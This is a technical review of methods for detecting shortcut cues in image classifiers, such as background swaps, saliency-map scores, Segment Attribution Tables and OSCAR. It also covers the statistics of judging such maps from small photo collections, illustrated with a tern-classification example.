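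### When the edit itself does the damage

The main problem with all these tests is that edited images are unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Sehwag and colleagues found that a ResNet-18's accuracy on one collection fell from 95% to 75% when they replaced the backgrounds with white, and to 46% when they used textures. Neither replacement is a natural scene, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of edit. Burgert and colleagues warn that their own filters may leave artefacts that affect a network independently of the feature the filters were meant to remove.

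Even a plain grey area can act as a cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines a vision transformer's attention head, one of the units that determine how much each image patch contributes. On many chest X-rays, this head concentrated on text in the top left corner. Covering the text with flat grey increased the head's attention to the corner, while filling the area with plausible tissue reduced it in 158 of 200 images.

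The best control is to make the same kind of edit without changing the cue. Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers failed this check, so pasting alone can have a noticeable effect. The check measures only the net change, so it misses answers that become wrong if equally many others become right. A second control, used in ImageNet-9, is to paste the object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, which also includes the effect of putting an object into an unfamiliar photograph.

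The following figures are invented. Suppose the warden had 100 test photographs of each species and obtained these results.

| Version of the test photographs | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% |
| Bird pasted back onto its own background | 90% |
| Bird on another background from the same species | 87% |
| Bird on a background from the other species | 61% |
| Colours matched to another outing with the same species | 89% |
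| Colours matched to an outing with the other species | 80% |

The background swap lowers accuracy by 31 points. Pasting accounts for 2 of them and an unfamiliar background for another 3. The remaining 26 are the effect of using the other species' backgrounds. Matching the colours lowers accuracy by 12 points, but 3 of those also occur with colours from the same species, which leaves 9. This classifier therefore relies on both background and colour. The two effects cannot be added up, because reeds and sand also differ in colour, so part of the 9 points may already be in the 26. Accuracy after the background swap is 61%, still above 50%, so the bird outweighs the background in most photographs.

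Another control is to let the network adapt to the edit. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey and retrained only the last layer on these images. Transformers could then classify the grey-background images about as well as the originals, but the other networks could not. If accuracy recovers, the frozen layers still carry enough information about the object, and the original drop in accuracy came from how the old last layer used it. If accuracy stays low, either the edit disrupted the features or they already contained too little information about the object.

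The objection doesn't apply to unedited photographs that break the pattern, such as Forster's terns on sand. Even a handful of these is worth keeping out of the training set to check whether tests on the edited photographs lead to a similar conclusion.

### Cues inherited from pretraining

A classifier can also depend on cues it learned during pretraining, even if they never appeared in the warden's photographs. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using a linear classifier. Each training step changes the classifier's weights by a multiple of a training image. If none of the new images contains any trace of a cue, the weights that respond to it never change.

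To test this with real networks, they added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without squares. When they then added the square to test images, more correct answers became wrong than with a network pretrained on clean images. The effect was strongest when they fine-tuned only the last layer and weaker when they fine-tuned all layers. Several other architectures showed a weaker effect than the ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning.

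Ordinary ImageNet cues also persisted after fine-tuning. ImageNet networks associate yellow circles with tennis balls and chain patterns with fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and laid these patterns over the test pictures. The patterns shifted predictions strongly towards particular classes, even after full fine-tuning. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not show this shift. This comparison also answers the objection about edited images, since the patterns were equally unusual compared with the CIFAR-10 pictures that both kinds of network had trained on.

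Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that the effect of pretraining on bias fades as the number of fine-tuning photographs grows. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to recognise gender in photographs of faces, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network wrongly reported an attribute. With 1,024 photographs, the gender pretraining increased this bias for 4 of 11 attributes, compared with other kinds of pretraining. The effect disappeared at about 512 photographs for earrings, but only at about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. It lasted longer when the attribute was hard to see and strongly linked to gender in the new photographs. Two similar terns photographed in different habitats are likewise hard to tell apart and strongly linked to their backgrounds,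 and sixty photographs are far fewer than the 512 needed for earrings.

Modest changes to the new photographs can correct much of the inherited bias. Women made up 20% of the faces with eye bags in one of Wang and Russakovsky's collections. Raising this to 30% reduced the gap in false reports from 46 to 27 percentage points, with no loss in overall performance. A collection of only 128 photographs needed larger changes. Salman and colleagues removed the effect of the yellow square by adding squares to all classes at random during full fine-tuning. When they trained only the last layer, some of the effect remained. So if the warden suspects an inherited cue, the new photographs should show it equally often with both species, and fine-tuning should include all layers.

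Okonoda and colleagues compared networks with and without pretraining on one collection of skin images. Pretraining did not substantially raise accuracy on uninformative patches, except in VGG-16, and they concluded that the cues came from the collection itself. That is plausible, but in their main experiment VGG-16 had about the same accuracy, 80.21%, on all five sets of patches from this collection. If the networks mostly predicted the more common class, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

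Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for inherited behaviour inside the network. The attention head they studied had concentrated on the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays before fine-tuning, and it still did so in 121 of these after they fine-tuned every layer. But when they switched the head off in another fine-tuned classifier, only 5% of the predictions changed, and changes were no more common among the affected X-rays than among the rest. They think other heads carry the same information. Alternatively, the diagnoses may never have depended on the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnoses change would test this directly. DeGrave and colleagues did a similar test by swapping the side markers.

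## Measuring maps over a whole test set

Tests that edit the images can only check cues that someone already suspects, so the warden has to go back to the maps to look for others. Scoring the map of every test photograph gives neat and odd maps equal weight.

### Three scores and their chance levels

Most scores compare the map with an object mask, which records which pixels belong to the object. With sixty photographs, the warden could make the masks by drawing around every bird by hand. The simplest score is the foreground share, the fraction of a map's total heat that falls on the object. Zhou and colleagues used the same formula for planted cues, with the altered region in place of the object. The score is also called importance mass or pixel ratio. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses a box instead of an outline and calls the score the energy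 game.

If the object fills 40% of the image, a map with the same heat everywhere scores 40%, so a score of 60% is 1.5 times chance. For a bird that fills 10% of the image, 60% would be six times chance. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) corrects for object size by dividing the average heat per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. A uniform map has a ratio of 1, and the map with 60% of its heat on 40% of the image has a ratio of (0.4/0.6)/(0.6/0.4), or about 0.44. The ratio is less exact when boxes mark the objects, because the box around a slim, tilted aeroplane also contains a lot of sky.

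A few extreme pixels can dominate a sum of heat. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that plain gradients scored best on a ResNet-50 for this reason, and used a count instead. If the box around the object contains *n* pixels, the score is the fraction of the *n* hottest pixels that lie inside it. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so this problem should affect them less.

Mask overlap needs a threshold. Pixels hotter than the threshold form a region, and the score is the area this region shares with the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, uses only the hottest pixel of each map and counts how often it falls on the object. To be fair to coarse maps, that study also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object, which makes a square object 30 pixels wide four times as large a target.

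The table shows the scores of a map with no information when the object fills 40% of the image. The overlap figures assume the hot pixels are scattered at random. AUROC here is the probability that a random pixel on the object is hotter than a random pixel off it.

| Score | Chance level |
|---|---|
| Foreground share | 40% |
| Overlap, hottest 20% of pixels kept | 15% |
| Overlap, hottest 40% of pixels kept | 25% |
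| Overlap, all pixels kept | 40% |
| Pointing game | 40% |
| AUROC | 50% |

Lowering the threshold raises the overlap of a worthless map from 15% to 40%. The threshold also affects comparisons between real methods. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) retested five methods proposed as improvements on class activation mapping (CAM). Some spread the heat over more of the object, which looks like progress at a fixed threshold. With the best threshold for each method, none beat CAM by more than 0.2 percentage points on average. AUROC needs no threshold, and its chance level is 50% whatever the object's size.

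These chance levels are still too low for most photograph collections, because photographers put the object in the middle. The same study replaced every map with a round blob in the centre of the image. On the CUB birds, the box drawn from the blob matched the real one in 59.7% of the photographs, compared with 68.8% for CAM. The study chose the threshold that suited the blob best, but the result suggests that the 5.5% chance level Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used for their boxes on these birds was too low.

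The pointing game has the same weakness. On PASCAL VOC 2007, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, and CAM scored 80.8%. On photographs where the object was small and appeared with something else, the centre scored 42.6% and CAM 61.9%, so the gap between the two was wider on the harder photographs.

The warden can get a chance level that accounts for centring by scoring each map against the outline of a bird from a different photograph. If the foreground share averages 70% with the right outlines and 65% with the wrong ones, most of the score arises because both the heat and the birds tend to be in the middle of the photograph.

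### Does heat on the object mean a healthy classifier?

An object mask shows where the object is, which may not be where the classifier's evidence is. This limits the usual reading of the foreground share, in which a high share is a sign that the classifier has learned the object and a low one is a sign of a shortcut. For the same reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does not treat the outline of a bird as the correct answer for a map, and uses artificial shapes on backgrounds that carry no information about the class.

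In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the usual reading directly. They rendered images of 82 German traffic signs, with 500 training images of each. In one version, the linked one, each sign stood in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other, the random one, any sign could appear in any surroundings. They made both versions at three levels of variation in camera angle, which gave six datasets, and trained three kinds of convolutional network on each.

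They then used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP to measure the foreground share on 16,400 test images with linked backgrounds. For Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, they hid squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the results for signs seen from the front.

| Network | Training backgrounds | Share, Kernel SHAP | Share, Grad-CAM | Accuracy, linked test | Accuracy, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
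| ConvNeXt-Small | random | 65.9% | 54.7% | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | linked | 63.3% | 58.7% | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | random | 63.7% | 81.5% | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | linked | 61.9% | 68.7% | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| ResNet-50 | random | 74.2% | 91.9% | 99.81% | 99.77% |
| ResNet-50 | linked | 73.1% | 90.4% | 99.83% | 99.74% |

The foreground share does respond to the link, as it was lower for the network with linked backgrounds in 15 of 18 comparisons across all camera angles and both kinds of map. But it differs much more between architectures and between mapping methods. With Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Small trained on random backgrounds has a far lower foreground share than ResNet-50 trained on linked ones, although it had no reason to use the background and was slightly more accurate on both tests. So a foreground share, like the heat on a watermark, needs to be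 compared with that of another network of the same architecture, mapped in the same way.

The size of a difference is also a poor guide to the harm. Linked backgrounds lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny's share by almost 13 points in the Grad-CAM maps, but its accuracy on random backgrounds fell by only 0.05 points. On the linked test, the networks trained with linked backgrounds were slightly more accurate, by at most 0.04 points. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not in itself a fault, and that whether it is desirable depends on the classifier's purpose. That seems right, though the signs were so easy to recognise that the accuracies had almost no room to differ. On a harder task, the same shift of heat might have led to many more errors. The shares also come from one training run per dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the seed.

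Heat just outside the object can come from a feature the classifier is meant to use. When the networks had to recognise signs of only one shape, the foreground share measured with Kernel SHAP rose by 3 to 8 points. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network that has to distinguish circles from triangles uses the edge between the sign and the background. The single-shape networks also had 25 classes to separate instead of 82, which may explain part of the rise. A tern classifier that uses the outline of the bill would also need the pixels on both sides of that outline.

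The other half of the assumption, that heat on the object is reassuring, is less well supported. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained networks with an extra penalty that pushed the heat onto the clothes. This raised the foreground share by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy on images without the link between shortcut and class by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies that showed only the clothes raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but had a smaller effect on the maps than the penalty did.

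These networks were trained to produce good-looking maps, and an ordinary fine-tuned network is not, so the maps may differ more from the network's behaviour here than in the warden's case. Still, the foreground share can rise a lot while the classifier keeps using the shortcut. Showing only the clothes also helped less against the colour cast than against the square, because the cast covers the clothes too.

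In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found different results on artificial and medical images. The artificial task was to tell one cross from two, and a small box in the left or right corner indicated the correct class in training but the wrong class in testing. Networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also did better on the test. On medical images with regions marked by experts, the researchers found no strong relation between the overlap and how well a network performed on changed data. The artificial task also included a network trained on images with everything but the crosses scrambled, so it could not have learned the box. It did well on the test, but its average map still marked the box, which was a false alarm.

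### Averaging the heat by named part

A foreground share lumps together everything outside the object, so it would not show the warden whether the heat was on reeds, sand or a watermark. Hinns and Martens propose Segment Attribution Tables, which give each of these its own row.

The procedure starts with a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines the parts of an image that match a list of names. For horses and zebras, the list had twelve names, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. The next step takes the localisation map of the same image and averages the heat over each segment. If segment *s* contains *Z*_s pixels and *h*ᵢ is the heat of pixel *i*,

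*m*_s = |(1/*Z*_s) Σ_{i in s} *h*ᵢ|

Dividing by *Z*_s stops large segments from scoring high just because of their size. Positive and negative heat within a segment cancel out, because the absolute value is taken after averaging. The segments are then ranked within each image, with 1 for the hottest, and either the heat or the ranks are averaged over all the images. An auditor looks for segment names that consistently rank near the top but shouldn't.

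A segment's heat can be averaged over only the images that contain it, or over all images, with missing segments counted as zero. The two averages can rank a rare cue differently. In one of the published tables, the watermark had an average heat of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051, counting only images in which each appeared. If the watermark were in a fifth of the photographs and the mane in all of them, averaging over all images would lower the watermark's figure to 0.0027, below the mane's. The warden should therefore use the average over images that contain the segment, and note how many there are.

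The rows are labelled by name rather than position, so a watermark that appears in different corners of different images stays in one row. SpRAy would probably split it into several groups.

Hinns and Martens tested this with watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs. They trained a series of networks, each with a larger fraction of the training zebras watermarked, and tested every network on a set of photographs without watermarks and on the same set with its zebra photographs watermarked. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy on the two test sets stayed close until about 25% had one, when the gap was 3.6 points and the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3. Beyond that, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the gap grew to 50 points. By then the network was classifying photographs as zebra or horse by whether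 they had a watermark.

So the tables gave a signal while the accuracies were still nearly the same, and an auditor looking for a rare shortcut would face the same situation. However, pasting the watermark onto horses and recording the change in the logits would probably have shown the dependence early too. The evidence also depends on the rise in rank from network to network. Clark and colleagues found that maps tend to mark a watermark even when a network ignores it, so a high rank in a single table would not have proved much.

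The watermark was a known cue in this test because it was on the list of names. A segmentation model can generate its own segments, but Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels, missed objects and segments of the wrong size make the tables less useful, and that an expert has to oversee the list. An overcast tint has no outline, so it would never get a row in the tables.

The method takes the warden little work. The segmentation model is ready-made, and a list for terns might include bill, cap, wingtips, legs, reeds, sand, water, sky and text. With thirty photographs per species, a cue in 15% of one species' photographs would appear in four or five of them. The warden could look at these one by one, using the table mainly to find which ones to open.

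### Comparing the ranking of regions in three networks

Some cues have no name because people can't see them. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors can't reliably do so by looking. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such cues, called OSCAR. It requires every image to be labelled for the suspected cue, but nobody needs to know what the cue looks like.

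OSCAR uses three networks. The audited network predicts the class and may have learned to use the cue as a shortcut. The balanced network learns the same task from images in which the cue is equally common in every class. The cue network learns to predict the cue from those balanced images. If the audited network relies on the cue, its maps should resemble the cue network's maps more than the balanced network's maps do.

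To measure this, the procedure is:

1. Make a map of every test image with each of the three networks.
2. Divide the images into the same regions, such as squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and average the heat in each region.
3. Rank the regions within each map, from hottest to coolest.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives one list of ranks per network.
5. Correlate the audited network's list with the cue network's list, after removing what each has in common with the balanced network's list.

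The last step is a partial correlation. Write *r*_AC for the ordinary correlation between the lists of the audited and cue networks, and *r*_AB and *r*_CB for their correlations with the balanced network. Then

partial correlation = (*r*_AC − *r*_AB *r*_CB) / √((1 − *r*_AB²)(1 − *r*_CB²))

Suppose all three networks put most of their heat in the middle of the image, with *r*_AB = 0.9, *r*_CB = 0.8 and *r*_AC = 0.72. The audited and cue networks' maps are similar, but their partial correlation is zero because 0.9 × 0.8 is also 0.72. If *r*_AB were 0.5, *r*_CB 0.4 and *r*_AC 0.8, the partial correlation would be about 0.76, and the similarity would need an explanation other than the shared central heat.

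A permutation test then estimates how often such a value would arise by chance. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled lists correlate as strongly. This test is probably too lenient, because neighbouring squares are far from independent. A 224-pixel image has 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, but a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, so neighbouring squares have similar heat. Shuffling destroys that similarity, which makes strong chance correlations look rarer than they are.

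Achara and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, each with sex or gender as the cue. In the face task, the network classified hair as blond or not. The audited network's training set had 5,000 blond people, of whom 4,975 were women, and 5,000 others, of whom 4,975 were men. The chest X-rays had an equally strong link between sex and fluid around the lungs, and the brain scans had a similar one between sex and Alzheimer's disease. The regions for the brain scans came from an atlas of 95 parts of the brain.

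| Images | Training images, audited network | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10,000 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | 1,347 | 0.89 | – |

When Achara and colleagues weakened the link by adding more counterexamples, such as blond men and dark-haired women, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. This drop is more convincing than the earlier high values. They also repeated the training on the faces with 100 seeds, and the partial correlations stayed much the same.

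Checking whether a network contains information about the cue is a much poorer guide to whether it uses the cue. A simple classifier predicted gender from the audited face network's internal features with an AUROC of 0.982, but it also reached 0.972 on the balanced network's features.

OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the partial correlation. For faces, these were mainly in the lower part of the face, away from the hair. Achara and colleagues checked this by changing the ResNet-50 to give those regions less weight and the regions it shared with the balanced network more. Accuracy in the worst of the four hair-colour and gender groups rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged 21.1% when the regional weights were moved to random places. This is good evidence that the face regions mattered to the predictions. For the chest X-rays, the contributing regions were spread over the image,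 and the same change raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and slightly lowered it with InceptionV3.

The worst group's accuracy of 20.8% would have exposed the problem without any maps. Anyone who has the cue labels for OSCAR can also calculate each group's accuracy, which is simpler and measures the harm directly. The maps add the cue's location, which is of little use when the cue covers the whole image.

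The warden would struggle to supply the photographs OSCAR needs. Labelling sixty photographs as overcast or sunny takes a few minutes, but training the balanced network requires photographs that break the pattern. If five Forster's terns stand on sand and five common terns among reeds, the largest balanced set has five photographs of each combination, or twenty in all, before any are set aside for testing. A network fine-tuned on twenty photographs may produce different maps simply because it had less to learn from. The smallest training set in Achara and colleagues' experiments was the balanced set of brain scans, with 1,289 scans of 303 people.

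The method fails if reeds appear in every image of a Forster's tern and in no others, because the labels "reeds" and "Forster's tern" are then identical. The cue network and the audited network would be trained on the same task, and their maps would match whatever they had learned.

The images also have to line up, so that a given region shows the same part of the subject in every image. Faces cropped to a standard frame line up, and so do X-rays and scans matched to an atlas, but a tern may be flying left in one photograph and sitting on a post in the next. The warden could crop and turn the birds to a common position, but that would also remove most of the background. Pasting each bird onto both kinds of background would supply the missing combinations of bird and background, but every network in the comparison, including a new copy of the one being audited, would then have to train on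 pasted images.

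## How much a small sample can support

Sixty photographs are too few for OSCAR, and they also limit what the warden can conclude from simply counting maps. Suppose the warden sets aside 20 photographs for testing, maps all of them, and finds most of the heat on the bird in 18. That count could have been different for three reasons. Other test photographs might have had worse maps, a network fine-tuned on other photographs might have learned other cues, and another seed would have produced a different network from the same photographs.

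How much each of these three uncertainties matters depends on the claim. If the warden is going to use this one network for years, its training photographs and seed are settled, and the only uncertainty is how its maps would look on other birds. But a claim that fine-tuning on forty photographs teaches a network to look at terns also covers networks not yet trained, so all three uncertainties matter. They also all matter if the warden plans to retrain next spring.

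### Counting maps

If *k* of *n* maps look right and *p* = *k*/*n*, the limits of the 95% Wilson interval are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 18 maps out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. About 95% of samples produce an interval that contains the true share. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 77% to 103%. It is a poor choice for small samples because it can give limits above 100%, which no share can reach.

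A result of 18 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a network whose heat misses the bird in almost a third of new photographs. Even if none of the 20 maps shows a shortcut, up to about 14% of all maps could still show one. If a share *q* of all maps would show a shortcut, the probability that none of 20 does is (1 − *q*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 14%. (The Wilson interval puts the limit at 16%, because it divides the 5% between its two ends.) Shadman and colleagues and Sherifi and colleagues each showed four maps. With only four maps, the limit would be 53%, even if they had drawn them at random.

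The same calculation gives the chance of coming across a rare cue:

| Share of photographs with the cue | Chance that 5 maps include it | Chance that 20 maps include it | Maps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 14 |

These figures give only the chance that the cue appears in a mapped photograph. The map must also mark the cue, and the reader must notice it. If both happen in only half of the photographs that contain the cue, the chance of finding a cue present in 5% of photographs falls from 64% to 40% with 20 maps, and a 95% chance takes 119 maps instead of 59. A rehearsal with a planted cue would give the warden a rough estimate of how often both happen.

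Sampling is unnecessary when the aim is to find odd cues in the collection itself. If 3 of the 60 photographs have a watermark, a random sample of 20 has a 71% chance of including at least one of them. Mapping all 60 with Grad-CAM takes less than two seconds and includes all three. However, the network was trained on 40 of these photographs, so their maps can be grounds for suspicion but should not count towards the 18 out of 20.

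### When the calculations do not apply

The formulas rely on the test photographs being a random, independent sample of those the network will classify later. If the warden took them all in June, the interval applies only to June and not to autumn, when Forster's terns have lost their black caps.

Hand-picking examples breaks this assumption. Suppose only half of a network's maps highlight the bird. An author who wants four good maps for a figure will find them after looking at eight on average, and the figure will look the same as one from a network whose maps all highlight the bird. No formula can correct for this unless the reader knows how many maps the author passed over, and why.

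Showing only correct predictions is a less obvious form of picking. If a classifier relies on reeds, the photographs it gets wrong are mainly Forster's terns on sand and common terns among reeds. Leaving out these exceptions to the pattern removes the best evidence of the shortcut. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 chest X-rays that three networks all classified correctly at two stages of training. This was sensible because they wanted to see how maps change when the prediction does not, but their results apply only to the easier 72% of the images.

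Including the errors also lets the warden check whether their maps look different from those for correct findings. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found little difference. A DenseNet-121's heat was concentrated on the chest at every hospital, whether its findings were correct or wrong. The median scores were 1.55 to 1.67, on a scale where evenly spread heat scores 1. Someone who saw only the correct findings might have taken this concentration as a sign that the network was reliable.

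### Several photographs of the same bird

Sixty photographs rarely amount to sixty independent observations. Suppose they show 12 birds, five times each. If the map of one photograph looks right, the maps of the other four photographs of that bird probably do too, because the pose, the light and the background are similar. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity. It is 0 if photographs of the same bird are no more alike than photographs of different birds, and 1 if they all give the same result. With *m* photographs of each bird, the effective sample size is

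*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 photographs count as about 20. With *ρ* = 1 they would count as 12, one for each bird.

The effective size of the test set shrinks in the same way. If the 20 test photographs show only four birds, they count as about 7 independent photographs, and the interval for a result of 18 out of 20 widens from 70–97% to about 52–99%. This interval is itself rough, because four birds are too few to estimate *ρ* well. For a cue shared by all the photographs from an outing, such as flat light, only the number of outings matters. If 5% of all outings have that light, twenty photographs from five outings have a 23% chance of including it, the same as five photographs, one from each outing.

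Photographing more birds is therefore usually better than taking more pictures of each. If the warden already has several pictures of each bird, the simplest remedy is to choose one per bird at random as the test photograph before making any maps.

Near-duplicates do more damage when they are split between the training and test sets. Suppose 12 of the 20 test photographs come from the same bursts as training photographs. The network labels all 12 correctly because it was trained on nearly identical ones, and gets 5 of the other 8 right. The test score is 17 out of 20, or 85%, but accuracy on new birds is 5 out of 8, or 63%.

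The maps are misleading for the same reason. The network may recognise one particular bird by a stained feather. The map then highlights the bird and looks right, although the stain has nothing to do with the species. Retraining with other seeds would not expose the problem, because every new network would train on the same duplicates. The warden can avoid it by keeping all photographs of the same bird, and preferably all those from the same outing, on one side of the split.

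### How much maps change when a network is trained again

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, fine-tuned two copies of an InceptionV3 network to detect collapsed lungs, using 8,646 chest X-rays, and two more to detect pneumonia, using 12,039. The copies in each pair were about equally good, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907 for collapsed lungs and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. For each test image and each of eight kinds of map, the researchers used the structural similarity index to measure how similar the two copies' maps were.

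An average above 0.5 counted as a pass. Only two methods passed for collapsed lungs, and four passed for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed only for pneumonia. The threshold is arbitrary, but the study's supplement contains a better benchmark, the average similarity between one network's maps of randomly paired X-rays. The table shows both figures for the most and least repeatable methods. XRAI, the most repeatable, adds up integrated gradients over segments of the image.

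| Task | Method | Same X-ray, two networks | Different X-rays, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | XRAI | 0.643 | 0.631 |
| Collapsed lungs | SmoothGrad | 0.176 | 0.314 |
| Pneumonia | XRAI | 0.836 | 0.646 |
| Pneumonia | SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.315 |

For collapsed lungs, retraining the network changed the XRAI map about as much as switching to another X-ray did, and it changed the SmoothGrad map more than switching did. Grad-CAM's figures for different X-rays were 0.435 and 0.542. The higher figure was for pneumonia, so even maps of unrelated pneumonia X-rays would have passed the 0.5 test.

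XRAI's good result on pneumonia isn't necessarily a point in its favour. When Arun and colleagues ran a randomisation test on the network, the XRAI maps still had a similarity of 0.723 to the originals, so part of their repeatability probably comes from the X-ray rather than from anything the networks learned. The study also had only one pair of networks for each task, so it can't show how much the similarity varies between pairs.

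The ranking also depends on the measure used. The same group's shorter paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation on the pneumonia images. Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar between two architectures by that measure, whereas XRAI's were the most similar by structural similarity.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, varied the training images instead. They trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the models' Grad-CAM maps of the same test photographs. The maps looked much alike, with a structural similarity of 0.872. But the overlap between the 500 hottest pixels of each map was only 0.110, which corresponds to about 100 shared pixels.

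This second measure penalises Grad-CAM heavily for small shifts, because 500 pixels would fit inside half a cell of a ResNet-50's map. If the peak moves by one cell, the overlap falls to almost nothing, even if the rest of the map stays the same. Such a shift wouldn't matter for many purposes, but in a photo of a tern it could move the peak from the bill to the reeds behind it, and an auditor who looks mainly at the brightest spot would reach a different conclusion.

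Changing the training procedure had a larger effect than changing the photographs. Two publicly available ResNet-50s trained with different settings had a Grad-CAM similarity of 0.729 and an overlap of 0.070. Averaging the maps as SmoothGrad does raised the overlaps, but Ye and Farnia also show that it moves a map further from the network's actual gradients, so a more stable map can be less accurate.

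They also prove an upper bound on how much a plain gradient map can change when one training image is replaced. For a fixed number of training steps, the bound is proportional to 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of training images, so it is thousands of times looser for forty photographs than for 500,000. The bound does not predict how much a map will actually change, but there is no reason to assume that maps from a model trained on a small collection are as stable as those from one trained on ImageNet.

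Maps can also change a lot during fine-tuning, when a network already classifies well. Elangovan and Ting compared maps from before and after they unfroze most of the layers, taking the first set at the end of the frozen stage. They measured the overlap between the regions above 20% of each map's maximum.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
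| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears the most stable with one kind of map and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the network and mapping method together, and that nobody should report it from a single method. Their comparison suggests that freezing or unfreezing layers can change a map considerably even when the answer stays correct. It does not measure the effect of the random seed, because it compares two points in training.

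### Results from smaller collections

Studies of models fine-tuned on small image collections are still scarce, and none matches the warden's case exactly. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) come fairly close in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. They froze six pretrained networks, trained a small new part on top of each to predict the ratings, and repeated this ten times with different seeds and image splits. Each training set had about 960 images.

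For four of the networks, including a ResNet-152, the Grad-CAM maps from the ten runs were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.99. Their hottest 5% of pixels overlapped by 0.77 to 0.81. For DenseNet161 the correlation was 0.78 and the overlap 0.41, and for EfficientNetB3 they were 0.85 and 0.46. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well.

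The high agreement within each network is partly a result of the design. The pretrained layers were frozen, so all ten runs share the same feature maps and can differ only in the weights placed on them. Re Depaolini and Hasson also removed some channels from each network, using the same images that they then mapped, which may have affected the agreement. If the warden trains only the last layer, similar maps from several seeds are expected and add little evidence. If the warden fine-tunes every layer, agreement will probably be lower than these figures.

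Maps can also be stable but misleading, because networks that rely on the same shortcut will produce similar maps. In this study, the two VGG networks had some of the most consistent maps, yet they seemed to predict authenticity almost entirely from image quality. Once the researchers removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the networks' predictions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.03 with what was left.

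The one result on birds comes from *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which fine-tuned pretrained transformers on NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs. Two networks with the same pretraining but different seeds learned somewhat different visual concepts, with an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for networks with different pretraining. The choice of pretrained network therefore mattered more than the seed, though the comparison used a single pair of seeds and measured concepts rather than localisation maps.

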